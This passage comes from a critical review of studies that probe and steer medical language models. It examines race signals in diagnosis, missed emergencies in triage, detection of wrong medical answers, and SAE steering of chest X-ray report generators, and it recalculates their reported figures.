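The researchers then asked the models to guess each patient's race from indirect clues alone. Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the effect of the neurons for stated race corrected about 80 per cent of these errors, and all of Qwen's most common errors. Reversing the neurons for indirect clues worked less well. In Llama those neurons were more active, so a developer who chose neurons by activity would have picked the less effective ones.

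These corrections are less impressive than they sound because White was the right answer in every case they targeted, and the model had only three options. Once it could no longer write "Asian", it had a good chance of choosing correctly by elimination. Qwen also made only 27 of these errors. Stopping a model from naming a race may not stop race from affecting a diagnosis, and Hu and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

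None of these studies fine-tuned a language model. CAST's method of blocking artefact latents during training could in principle work for race, but the model might learn to use the same information in another way, and blocking the latents could remove useful clinical details. For now, the race latents are more useful for deciding what to test. If a latent for Black patients also activates on mentions of cocaine and prison, a developer can write pairs of notes that mention them and differ only in race, then check whether the model's answers differ within each pair, both before and after fine-tuning.

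## Correcting missed emergencies in patient triage

The race experiments were meant to stop a model from using information in its activations. In triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, researchers have instead tried to make a model act on signs of an emergency that a probe can read from its activations.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. The hazards included anaphylaxis and overdoses, but also missed prescriptions and privacy problems, so not all were emergencies.

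Each model was prompted to assess each message for a care coordinator and recommend an action. A program searched the answer for phrases such as "call 911", "call your doctor" or "same day", and counted the hazard as detected if it found one. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45 per cent) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases. Steerling-8B, a model built to be interpretable, detected 51 hazards and wrongly flagged 78 benign cases.

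In Steerling, the researchers changed the strengths of named concepts. In Qwen, they changed SAE latents in one experiment and added a direction to the activations in two others. These are the main results, with the random controls:

| Model | Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling | Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
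| Steerling | Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen | Hazard latents strengthened | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen | Random latents strengthened | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen | Direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen | Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen | Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
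| Qwen | Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen | Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen | Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The Steerling results cover only the physician-written cases.

### Named concepts in Steerling

Steerling is a concept bottleneck model, which means that it makes its predictions partly through a layer of concepts that people can name. The developers choose the concepts before training, so nobody has to find them afterwards with an SAE. For each token, the layer gives every concept a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up their vectors:

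f = Σ aⱼeⱼ

Here aⱼ is the weight of concept j and eⱼ is its vector. A researcher can overwrite any weight while the model runs. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model has about 33,000 named concepts, another 100,000 or so that it learned without labels, and a separate path for whatever the concepts don't capture.

For each case, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with its type of hazard in the other cases. They then set these concepts' weights to values from 0 to 1. If the concepts represented danger, raising their weights should have improved detection. The best fixed value was zero, but it still lost more correct detections than it gained.

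The selected concepts had an average weight of only about 0.05, so reducing them to zero was a small change, yet Steerling then missed more than half of the hazards it had previously detected. The model may have been answering almost at random. After the researchers suppressed randomly chosen concepts, it flagged 31 per cent of the hazards it had previously missed and 38 per cent of those it had previously detected, so its first answer barely predicted its second. Running the unchanged model twice would show how many answers change without any intervention.

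Steerling was also a poor choice for this task because it is a base model, with no training in following instructions (Nguyen, 2026). In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen, who works at Guide Labs, reports much better results for steering the subject of a text. Across 2,000 samples, steering raised the average score for expressing a chosen concept from 0.015 to 0.783, with some loss of writing quality. But another language model gave the scores, and making a model write about a topic such as tenants and landlords is easier than making it recognise an overdose.

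Basu and colleagues attribute their result to the concepts having little influence, citing the 99.92 per cent of weights that were below 0.01. Guide Labs, however, reports that more than 84 per cent of the contribution to each token passes through the concept layer. Both could be true, because most concepts are irrelevant to any one message and the 84 per cent includes the unlabelled concepts, which the triage experiment didn't alter.

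### An SAE trained on 400 cases

No SAE existed for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the researchers trained one on 62,662 token activations from layer 14, all from the same 400 cases. That is fewer than four activations for each of the SAE's 16,384 latents, and a tiny fraction of the 4 billion tokens used for general SAEs of about this size.

The resulting SAE had an average of 1,455 latents active on each token, compared with the 100 allowed by the Qwen3-8B SAEs in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026). With so many latents active at once, it is unlikely that each one represents a clear concept. The researchers found that 3,695 latents were associated with hazards. But because most of the hazards were in physician-written cases, a latent that responded to the physician's writing style would also have been associated with hazards.

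They set the 20 latents most associated with hazards to their average strength in correctly detected cases, and then to twice that strength. In both versions, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. No hazard changed from missed to detected or from detected to missed, and the random control gave the same result.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the intervention. This is hard to believe, because a reconstruction from such a poorly trained SAE should change some answers whichever latents the researchers choose. A programming error that kept the altered activations from reaching the next layer would also leave every answer unchanged. Comparing next-token probabilities with and without the intervention would show which explanation is right.

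The experiment therefore shows at most that this SAE and this procedure didn't work, not that SAE steering fails in triage. In Ahsan and Wallace's race experiment, strengthening one latent from a well-trained SAE changed most of the answers.

### Adding a direction to Qwen's activations

The researchers used the logit lens to choose a layer for the next experiment. This method converts the activation at an earlier layer into scores for every token, as the model normally does only after the last layer. They tracked the ranks of words such as "911", "emergency" and "ambulance". Even at the last layer, these words ranked on average about 13,000th out of 152,000 in the cases the model got right.

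The researchers conclude that the model represents hazards in a distributed way rather than through individual words. However, they measured the ranks at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes the first word of its answer, and few answers begin with "ambulance".

The ranks differed most between detected and missed hazards at layer 22. At that layer, the researchers subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, scaled the result to length 1, and added it to the last token's activation at various strengths. They call this activation patching, but it is steering. The fourth method does the same at layer 23, so the study's four methods include only three kinds of intervention.

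The paper calls the layer 23 direction a truthfulness separator vector. The name comes from *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025), where it refers to a different technique. Park and colleagues train a vector, starting from as few as 32 labelled answers, and add it to the activations after the model has finished writing. The vector pushes true and false answers into separate clusters, and the method scores a new answer by which cluster it is closer to. They designed the method to detect false answers, not to correct them, so the triage results aren't evidence against it.

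At a steering strength of 1, neither direction was better than a random one. Each improved about as many answers as it worsened. The way the model generated text may partly explain this, because the researchers sampled tokens at random for the original answers but always chose the most probable token for the steered ones.

The stronger directions probably had a real effect. At a strength of 5, the layer 23 direction gained 10 detections overall, while a random direction lost 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at a strength of 10, so the best result has no matching control. They also tested each direction on the same 65 detected and 79 missed hazards they had used to calculate it, so the gain on new patients would probably be smaller.

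### From 45 to 56 per cent

With the strongest steering, Qwen detected 65 + 19 − 4 = 80 of the 144 hazards, which raised its sensitivity from 45 to 56 per cent. This is an improvement only if the steered model doesn't raise too many false alarms. The paper doesn't report how many it raised, although the researchers had 256 benign cases they could have used to count them.

Steering will probably cause more false alarms because it adds the same vector to every case, whether or not the case contains a hazard. Suppose a model recommends urgent care when an internal score exceeds 5, and a missed overdose scores 4 while a mild cold scores 3.5. If steering adds 2 to both scores, the model catches the overdose but also recommends urgent care for the cold. Lowering the threshold to 3 would have the same effect, and neither change would make the model better at telling the two patients apart.

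In practice, steering could add many more false alarms than detections because hazards were rare in the real messages. Among 1,000 such messages, about 60 would contain a hazard. If steering raised both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by 10 percentage points, it would find 6 more hazards and cause 94 more false alarms.

Some of the corrections may also be changes in wording. The scoring program searched for "call your doctor", but Qwen's answers were addressed to a care coordinator and often used phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When the researchers used a better set of phrases, the unsteered model's sensitivity rose from 45 to 73 per cent, so about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards were answers that recommended action in other words. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the comparison because they scored steered and unsteered answers the same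 way. But if steering only made "call your doctor" appear more often, the original program would still count that as a correction.

Scoring has caused similar problems in tests of larger models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports on six frontier models tested on four emergency cases. The models appeared to miss 50 per cent of the emergencies when they answered freely, compared with 17 per cent in the original test format. In every free-text "miss", the model had recommended same-day care, and most of these answers gave a plan that depended on the patient's reply.

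### The 53-point gap

In the triage study, Basu and colleagues mainly claim that Qwen represents hazards almost perfectly but often fails to act on them. A linear probe at layer 23 separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They subtract the model's sensitivity of 45.1 per cent from the AUROC and call the 53-point difference a "knowledge-action gap".

AUROC and sensitivity measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't make sense. A model could rank every hazard above every benign case, for an AUROC of 1, and still miss half of the hazards if its threshold were too high. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96 per cent of the cases correctly and Qwen 70 per cent, a gap of 26 points. Even this comparison favours the probe, which had labelled examples to learn from.

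The mixture of cases creates another problem. Since 132 of the 144 hazards were physician-written and 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages, a probe could do well just by recognising who wrote the text. Basu and colleagues don't calculate how well, but their case counts are enough to do so. For a classifier that only answers yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of hazards it flags and the share of benign cases it leaves alone:

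AUROC = (132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 ≈ 0.83

This hypothetical probe contains no medical knowledge, yet it would also classify 80 per cent of the cases correctly, more than Qwen did.

The paper reports probe results only for all 400 cases together, when separate results for the two sources would have been more informative. But the overall score does put limits on what they could be. An AUROC of 0.9816, the unrounded figure, means that the probe put about 1.84 per cent of all pairs of one hazard and one benign case in the wrong order. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 such pairs, so about 680 were wrong. The physician-written cases form 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs among themselves. Even if all the errors were in this group, the AUROC within it would still be about 0.92. (The limits are approximate if the researchers averaged the score over several test groups.)

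So the probe did detect hazards, at least in cases written by a physician. The evidence for real messages is much weaker. They form only 12 × 188 = 2,256 pairs, so the same 680 errors would allow an AUROC as low as 0.70.

It is also unclear how much the probe's success depends on Qwen's understanding of the case. The AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer the researchers tested, before the model had done much processing, so the wording of the case alone may be enough to identify most hazards. A classifier trained on word counts would be a good control.

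Fraile Navarro and colleagues provide better evidence that models represent urgency. They based all 60 of their vignettes on a single benchmark, so their probes couldn't rely on differences between doctors' cases and patients' messages. In two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B, probes identified emergencies with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, whether the model had to choose a letter or could answer freely. But in the multiple-choice format, the urgency signal was weaker at the token where the model chose its answer, and the medical latents the researchers had identified were inactive there.

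This suggests one reason why steering had so little effect in the triage study. The probe used the average of the activations over the whole prompt, but the researchers changed the activations only at the last token. They also steered along the direction that separates detected hazards from missed ones, rather than the direction that separates hazards from benign cases. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.50. The experiment therefore didn't test the most direct way of using the probe's results.

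### Stating the cost of a missed emergency

If the threshold is the main problem, a developer can try to change it with a prompt. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested this on cases from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. The service had caught only 48 per cent of the emergencies and had wrongly sent about 10 per cent of the other patients to hospital.

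Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered the service, and five other models to estimate the probability that each patient needed emergency care. With the models set to reason at length, the AUROCs of these estimates were between 0.95 and 0.99 for the four models in their main comparison. In separate prompts, they told the models how much worse it was to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. In theory, this cost ratio determines the best threshold:

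threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model should recommend emergency care whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

When missed emergencies were weighted 5 or 10 times as heavily as unnecessary referrals, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50 per cent more emergencies without sending more patients to hospital unnecessarily. Changing a threshold normally improves one of these at the expense of the other, so the model's original decisions must have been worse than its own estimates allowed. On a larger set of cases that included less clear-cut emergencies, it caught about 30 per cent more, and unnecessary referrals rose slightly.

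These numbers are less precise than they look. The 64 emergencies in the main test come from only four cases, each with 16 versions that vary details such as the patient's race and sex. The larger set has 640 emergencies based on about 40 cases. Yamin and colleagues also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because the version from the earlier study is no longer available.

The method may not work for small models like Qwen 2.5 7B. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the cost ratio with reasoning turned off. Basu and colleagues tried adding a safety warning to the prompt only in Steerling, so nobody has compared prompting with the best steering result on the same model.

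When prompting doesn't work, Yamin and colleagues suggest asking the model for a probability and applying a threshold to it outside the model. A hospital could choose the threshold using cases its own clinicians have reviewed. This works even if the probabilities are consistently too high or too low, as long as the model ranks patients well.

### Detecting false medical answers

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, report a similar gap between detection and control. They gave about 21,000 medical questions to three 7-billion-parameter medical models (BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA) and to the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from two exam sets, MedMCQA and MedQA, and from two versions of PubMedQA, one with expert labels and one generated automatically. They trained probes on the activations of feed-forward neurons at the start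 of each answer to predict whether the answer would be wrong.

The probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86, and probes on 500 randomly chosen neurons did almost as well. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many neurons. But the models made far more mistakes on some datasets than on others. BioMistral got 61 per cent of MedMCQA wrong and less than 5 per cent of the automatically generated PubMedQA questions. As in the triage study, a probe could score well by recognising where a question came from. The fourth column below shows the AUROC of a detector that knows only the dataset, calculated from the paper's error rates:

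| Model | Probe, all datasets | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone | Probe, MedMCQA only | Probe, MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the difference between the two exam datasets explains nearly all of the probes' overall score, and the probes were poor at finding wrong answers within either dataset. The Llama probe worked much better. A version trained only on MedMCQA reached 0.76 on MedQA, so it had learned something that applies to more than one exam.

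The researchers then tried to reduce wrong answers. They steered the model using the neurons that contributed most, the main direction of variation in the activations, and the difference between the average activations for wrong and correct answers. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they calculated the directions on one part of the data and tested them on another. Their controls included random neurons, unrelated directions and a steering strength of zero.

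Steering the selected neurons changed the models' output by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.004, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.010. Stronger steering didn't make correct answers more likely. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit after correction for multiple tests. Some of these tests had little chance of detecting a benefit, because for several models the held-out part of the generated PubMedQA questions contained fewer than 50 wrong answers.

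This is better evidence against steering than the triage study provides, but it has limits too. Changes of about 0.01 are so small that the interventions may have been too weak, even at the highest strength the researchers tried. If they calculated the directions from all the datasets together, those directions may mostly distinguish exam questions from questions about research abstracts, and steering along them probably wouldn't correct anything. Llama's results on the two exam datasets are the most informative, because the probe clearly detected wrong answers there and steering still didn't help.

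### Using the probe as an alarm

Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model's answer alone and using the probe to flag cases for a person to review. This would avoid the off-target effects of steering, and a hospital could choose how many false alarms to accept. The probe would first have to beat an ordinary text classifier trained on the same labels, because the classifier doesn't need access to the model's activations. The probe would also need testing on many more real messages, because 12 hazards are too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

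They also suggest that fine-tuning might succeed where steering failed, since it can change how the model turns information into an answer. Neither they nor Vankadaru and colleagues tested this, and other researchers have reported success in steering radiology reports, so it is too early to rule out either approach. Researchers could test both by training Qwen with LoRA on half of the physician-written cases and using the same half to build a probe and a steering vector. They could then compare all three with a prompt that states the harm a missed emergency can cause, using new patient messages and allowing each method the same number of false alarms.

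## Reducing errors in radiology reports

In the triage study, strengthening SAE latents changed none of the model's answers, but the SAE was too poorly trained for a fair test. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen et al., 2026) reports better results from steering three vision-language models that write reports on chest X-rays: RadVLM (8 billion parameters), LLaVA-Rad (7 billion) and CheXOne (3 billion).

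The researchers report relative increases of 5.4, 7.2 and 17.0 per cent in a composite of automatic scores. These figures do not measure reductions in the number of errors. For RadVLM, the only model for which the researchers break errors down by type, the total number of errors on the main test set rose.

### The GREEN score

The composite depends mostly on GREEN, which Ostmeier and colleagues introduced in *GREEN* (2024). A language model compares the generated report with the radiologist's original and lists the findings that match. It then sorts the errors into six types: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, and false or missing comparisons with an earlier scan. It also judges whether each error is clinically significant. The model learned to do this from analyses written by GPT-4. The score is:

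GREEN = M / (M + E)

The score is M/(M + E), where M is the number of matching findings and E is the number of significant errors. Suppose a report gets two findings right, misses two others and adds one that isn't in the original. M is 2 and E is 3, so the score is 2/5, or 0.40. If steering recovers one of the missing findings but adds two more false ones, M is 3 and E is 4. The score rises to 3/7, or 0.43, even though the report has one more error.

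This happens because a recovered finding both adds a match and removes an error. It takes 1/GREEN new false findings to cancel out one recovered finding, or about 3.6 for a report that scores 0.28, RadVLM's average. If a report has no matches, its score is already 0, so extra false findings don't lower it.

### Testing latents one at a time

The researchers used MIMIC-CXR, the chest X-ray branch of MIMIC, and removed references to earlier scans. This left 230,980 pairs of images and reports for training and validation, and 3,314 for testing. For each model, they trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on activations from only 3,000 reports. In the four layers of RadVLM that they steered, 77 to 85 per cent of the latents never activated.

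They kept about 500 latents per layer whose average activation differed most between the worst and best quarters of reports. They then switched off each latent in turn, had the model rewrite 100 validation reports, and calculated its effect on each type of error:

Δ = errors per report with the latent off − errors per report with it on

Latents with a negative Δ seem to cause that error and go on a list to suppress, while those with a positive Δ seem to prevent it and go on a list to boost. Choosing latents by Δ is better than relying on their labels because Δ measures what each latent does to the report.

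During steering, the method sets the suppressed latents to zero and doubles the boosted ones, which turns the latent strengths z into z′. It then adds part of the resulting change to the activation:

x′ = x + α(decode(z′) − decode(z))

Like CAST, this method keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. α was 0.2 in RadVLM, so suppressing a latent reduced its contribution by a fifth and boosting it added a fifth. α was 0.5 in the other two models. The researchers chose these settings using 200 validation reports and ran the final test once.

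Some of the screening results look unreliable. For 494 of the 500 latents at layer 24, switching off the latent increased false findings, and it is unlikely that nearly every latent specifically prevents them. All the comparisons used the same 100 unsteered reports, so if those happened to contain few false findings, almost any disturbance would seem to add some.

Latent 15810 at layer 16 supposedly prevented 30 false findings in the 100 reports. But in a larger set it was clearly active in only 43 of 9,951 reports, so a sample of 100 would most likely contain no reports that activate it. It activates when the model gets stuck repeating that the patient has a prosthetic aortic valve, so a single looping report could account for all 30 false findings.

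### What the percentages measure

The composite gives GREEN a weight of 40 per cent. Another 30 per cent comes from RadGraph, which compares clinical terms and the relations between them, and 20 per cent from CheXbert, which compares labels for 14 common findings. The last 10 per cent comes from BERTScore, a measure of similarity in wording and meaning. These are the results on the MIMIC-CXR test set:

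| Model | GREEN, unsteered | GREEN, steered | Composite, unsteered | Composite, steered | Reported relative gain in composite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 5.4 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5 | 31.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 7.2 |
| CheXOne | 22.3 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 17.0 |

The 17.0 per cent gain for CheXOne appears to be a mistake. With the stated weights, its unsteered composite should be 26.6 instead of 25.0, which makes the gain about 9.7 per cent. GREEN rose by 1.0 to 2.9 points, and the increase was significant in a bootstrap test for all three models.

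Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compare each steered model only with the same model without steering. They don't report comparisons with random latents, a better prompt or another steering method, so the test can't show that these particular latents produced the gains. They don't claim that steering can replace fine-tuning, and describe its improvement as moderate by comparison. Steering's main practical advantage is that it takes less computing time. Preparing RadVLM for steering took about 27 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 350 for reinforcement learning.

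### Fewer omissions, more false findings

The researchers also tested RadVLM on IU-Xray, a collection of X-rays from Indiana University, with the same latents and settings. These are the numbers of significant errors in both test sets:

| Error type | MIMIC-CXR, unsteered | MIMIC-CXR, steered | IU-Xray, unsteered | IU-Xray, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | 2,140 | 2,363 |
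| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | 6,498 | 5,648 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | 203 | 279 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | 310 | 245 |
| False or missing comparison | 265 | 202 | 414 | 317 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | 9,565 | 8,852 |

On MIMIC-CXR, missing findings fell by 8 per cent, but false findings rose by 21 per cent. The paper presents the method as a way to reduce hallucinations, although most people use that word to mean false findings. The results were better on IU-Xray, where total errors fell by 7 per cent, but false findings still increased. The IU-Xray results also show that the effect isn't limited to one hospital's reports.

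The pattern resembles a lower threshold for mentioning a finding, which may also have been the effect of steering in triage. Switching off 80 of the 500 latents at layer 16 reduced false findings but increased missing ones, as would be expected if those latents make the model more likely to report findings. RadVLM's RadGraph and CheXbert scores also improved on MIMIC-CXR, which the researchers take as evidence that the gain is real. But both are F1 scores, which can rise when a model that omits too many findings starts to mention more.

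The researchers argue that the extra false findings come from fuller reports that repeat some template phrases, and that missing a collapsed lung is worse than describing a normal heart twice. That is true, but some of the additions are more serious than repetition. In one published example, steering added a spinal compression deformity that wasn't in the radiologist's report. In another, it added fluid around the lung and a partly collapsed area of lung to an otherwise normal study.

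### Shared boosts and model-specific suppressors

The paper's title refers to a comparison between the three models. For each model, the researchers took the top 100 latents to boost and the top 100 to suppress in each layer, and recorded which type of error each latent affected most. The resulting error profiles were similar across models for boosted latents, with overlap scores of 0.65 to 0.75 (1 means identical), and less similar for suppressed latents, with scores of 0.41 to 0.58.

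They think boosted latents represent good writing habits that any model trained on radiology reports would learn, such as checking each part of the chest in order, stating what is absent, and mentioning old fractures or implants. Suppressed latents represent stock phrases each model picked up from its own training. For example, one becomes active near the end of a report, where RadVLM tends to add "No pleural effusions. No pulmonary edema. No pneumonia."

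This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. Each profile gives only the share of latents that mainly affect each of four error types, so two models could have identical profiles even if their latents had unrelated meanings. False and missing findings also make up 86 per cent of RadVLM's errors on MIMIC-CXR. If switching off any useful latent makes a report generally worse, it will mostly add those two types of error in every model. Switching off random latents would show how much similarity to expect from general damage.

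Some latents prevent one type of error but cause another. Switching off latent 1925 at layer 16 added 37 missing findings per 100 reports but removed 8 wrong locations. If a latent is listed as both preventing and causing errors, the method suppresses it. Latent 1925 ranks near the top of both lists, so the method would probably weaken the latent that did most to prevent missing findings at that layer. A hospital might prefer to leave it unchanged, since a finding in the wrong place at least draws attention to the image.

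### Steering named concepts in MAIRA-2

An earlier study, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025), chose latents by their labels and had much less success. The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of MAIRA-2, Microsoft's 7-billion-parameter model for reporting on chest X-rays. They had GPT-4o label the latents from the text alone, because they didn't trust it to interpret the images. They then tested how well each label predicted when its latent would be active.

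Only 288 labels (1.8 per cent) had an F1 above 0.75, and 46 per cent scored below 0.5. The well-labelled latents represent useful concepts, including chest tubes, pacemakers, enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs and changes since an earlier scan. Others represent features of the writing, such as a note that someone had telephoned the results to a doctor.

Bouzid and colleagues steered with 67 latents, chosen because they had good labels or seemed likely to work. They added each latent's direction at every token in 7,906 reports. GPT-4o then scored how much the intended concept changed and how much everything else did. Even for the best latent, only 11.3 per cent of reports changed in the intended way without other changes. Across all the latents, about 35 per cent of reports didn't change noticeably, and off-target changes were more common than intended ones. For example, strengthening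 the latent for telephoned results added a collapsed lung to one report but didn't add any mention of a telephone.

The best latent represents clear lungs. In one case, steering replaced the original report's description of a new opacity "concerning for pneumonia" with "The lungs are clear." GPT-4o gave the change full marks for the intended effect and zero for side effects. These scores were correct under the scoring rules, but in a hospital the change could delay treatment.

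Different steering methods may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 by adding the same vector whatever the X-ray showed. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues multiplied the strength of latents, which has no effect on latents that are inactive, so their method depends more on what the model has detected in the image. Bouzid and colleagues also found that latents which were active more often were easier to steer, so rare findings may be the hardest to control.

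### Simple baselines and side effects

In 2025, a benchmark called AxBench cast doubt on SAE steering in general. A model has to follow an ordinary instruction while including a given concept, such as baseball, and another model rates its response for fluency, relevance and use of the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning did far better than SAE steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that AxBench used badly chosen latents. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and set a separate steering strength for each. With some sets of tags, steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but prompting still did better.

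The comparison with LoRA is also uncertain because LoRA's score comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so they may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

Their reply supports Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' decision to choose latents carefully, but it makes the lack of a prompting baseline harder to justify. If the boosted latents represent habits such as checking the bones and listing every device, a developer could ask for those in the prompt. The models' narrow training might prevent them from following such an instruction, but that would be easy to test.

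Testing latents by rewriting reports also takes a lot of work. Screening 500 latents in each of four layers, with 100 reports per latent, requires generating about 200,000 reports for each model. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which latents would steer with few side effects before steering with any of them.

For 300 latents in each of four small or medium-sized general models, Duan measured whether each latent changed the model's output in a consistent direction across different texts, and how many latents in a later layer it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on the output. Duan tried to predict these two properties from information available without steering, such as how close the latent's direction was to those of other latents and which words it made more likely.

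In Llama 3.1 8B, latents that Duan predicted would be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later latents than those predicted to be messy, but their effects were no more consistent. The predicted-clean latents did better on both measures in GPT-2, but only on consistency in Pythia 70M. The benefit in Gemma-2-2B was small. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the method for each one.

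This could reduce the number of latents to test, but it can't replace testing on reports. A latent that disturbs few others might still remove the mention of a collapsed lung from the report, and one that disturbs many might only change the wording.

### Review by radiologists

Automatic scores are adequate for comparing settings during development, but not for showing that steered reports are safer. Neither radiology study reports a review by radiologists. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that GREEN is only a stand-in for radiologists' judgement. They used it both to choose the latents and to evaluate the result, so any systematic errors in GREEN could affect both steps.

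GREEN compares the generated report with the original report, not with the X-ray. Radiologists don't write down everything they see, so some of the 1,112 extra "false findings" on MIMIC-CXR may be real. Others may be dangerous inventions, and the total doesn't show how many are of each kind.

The GREEN score also gives all significant errors the same weight. In one IU-Xray example, the radiologist had described a dense nodule in the right lung, probably left by an old infection. The steered report omitted the nodule and described the lungs as clear, yet its score rose from 0 to 0.75, partly because its description of the heart was closer to the original. A radiologist might be more concerned about the missing nodule than the description of the heart, because the same omission in another patient could mean that a cancer is missed.

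A useful review would give radiologists the images and reports without telling them which reports came from steering. For comparison, some reports should come from a better prompt and some from steering with random latents. The radiologists could start with cases where steering added or removed a finding that needs urgent treatment, then check a random sample of the rest instead of reading all 3,314 reports.
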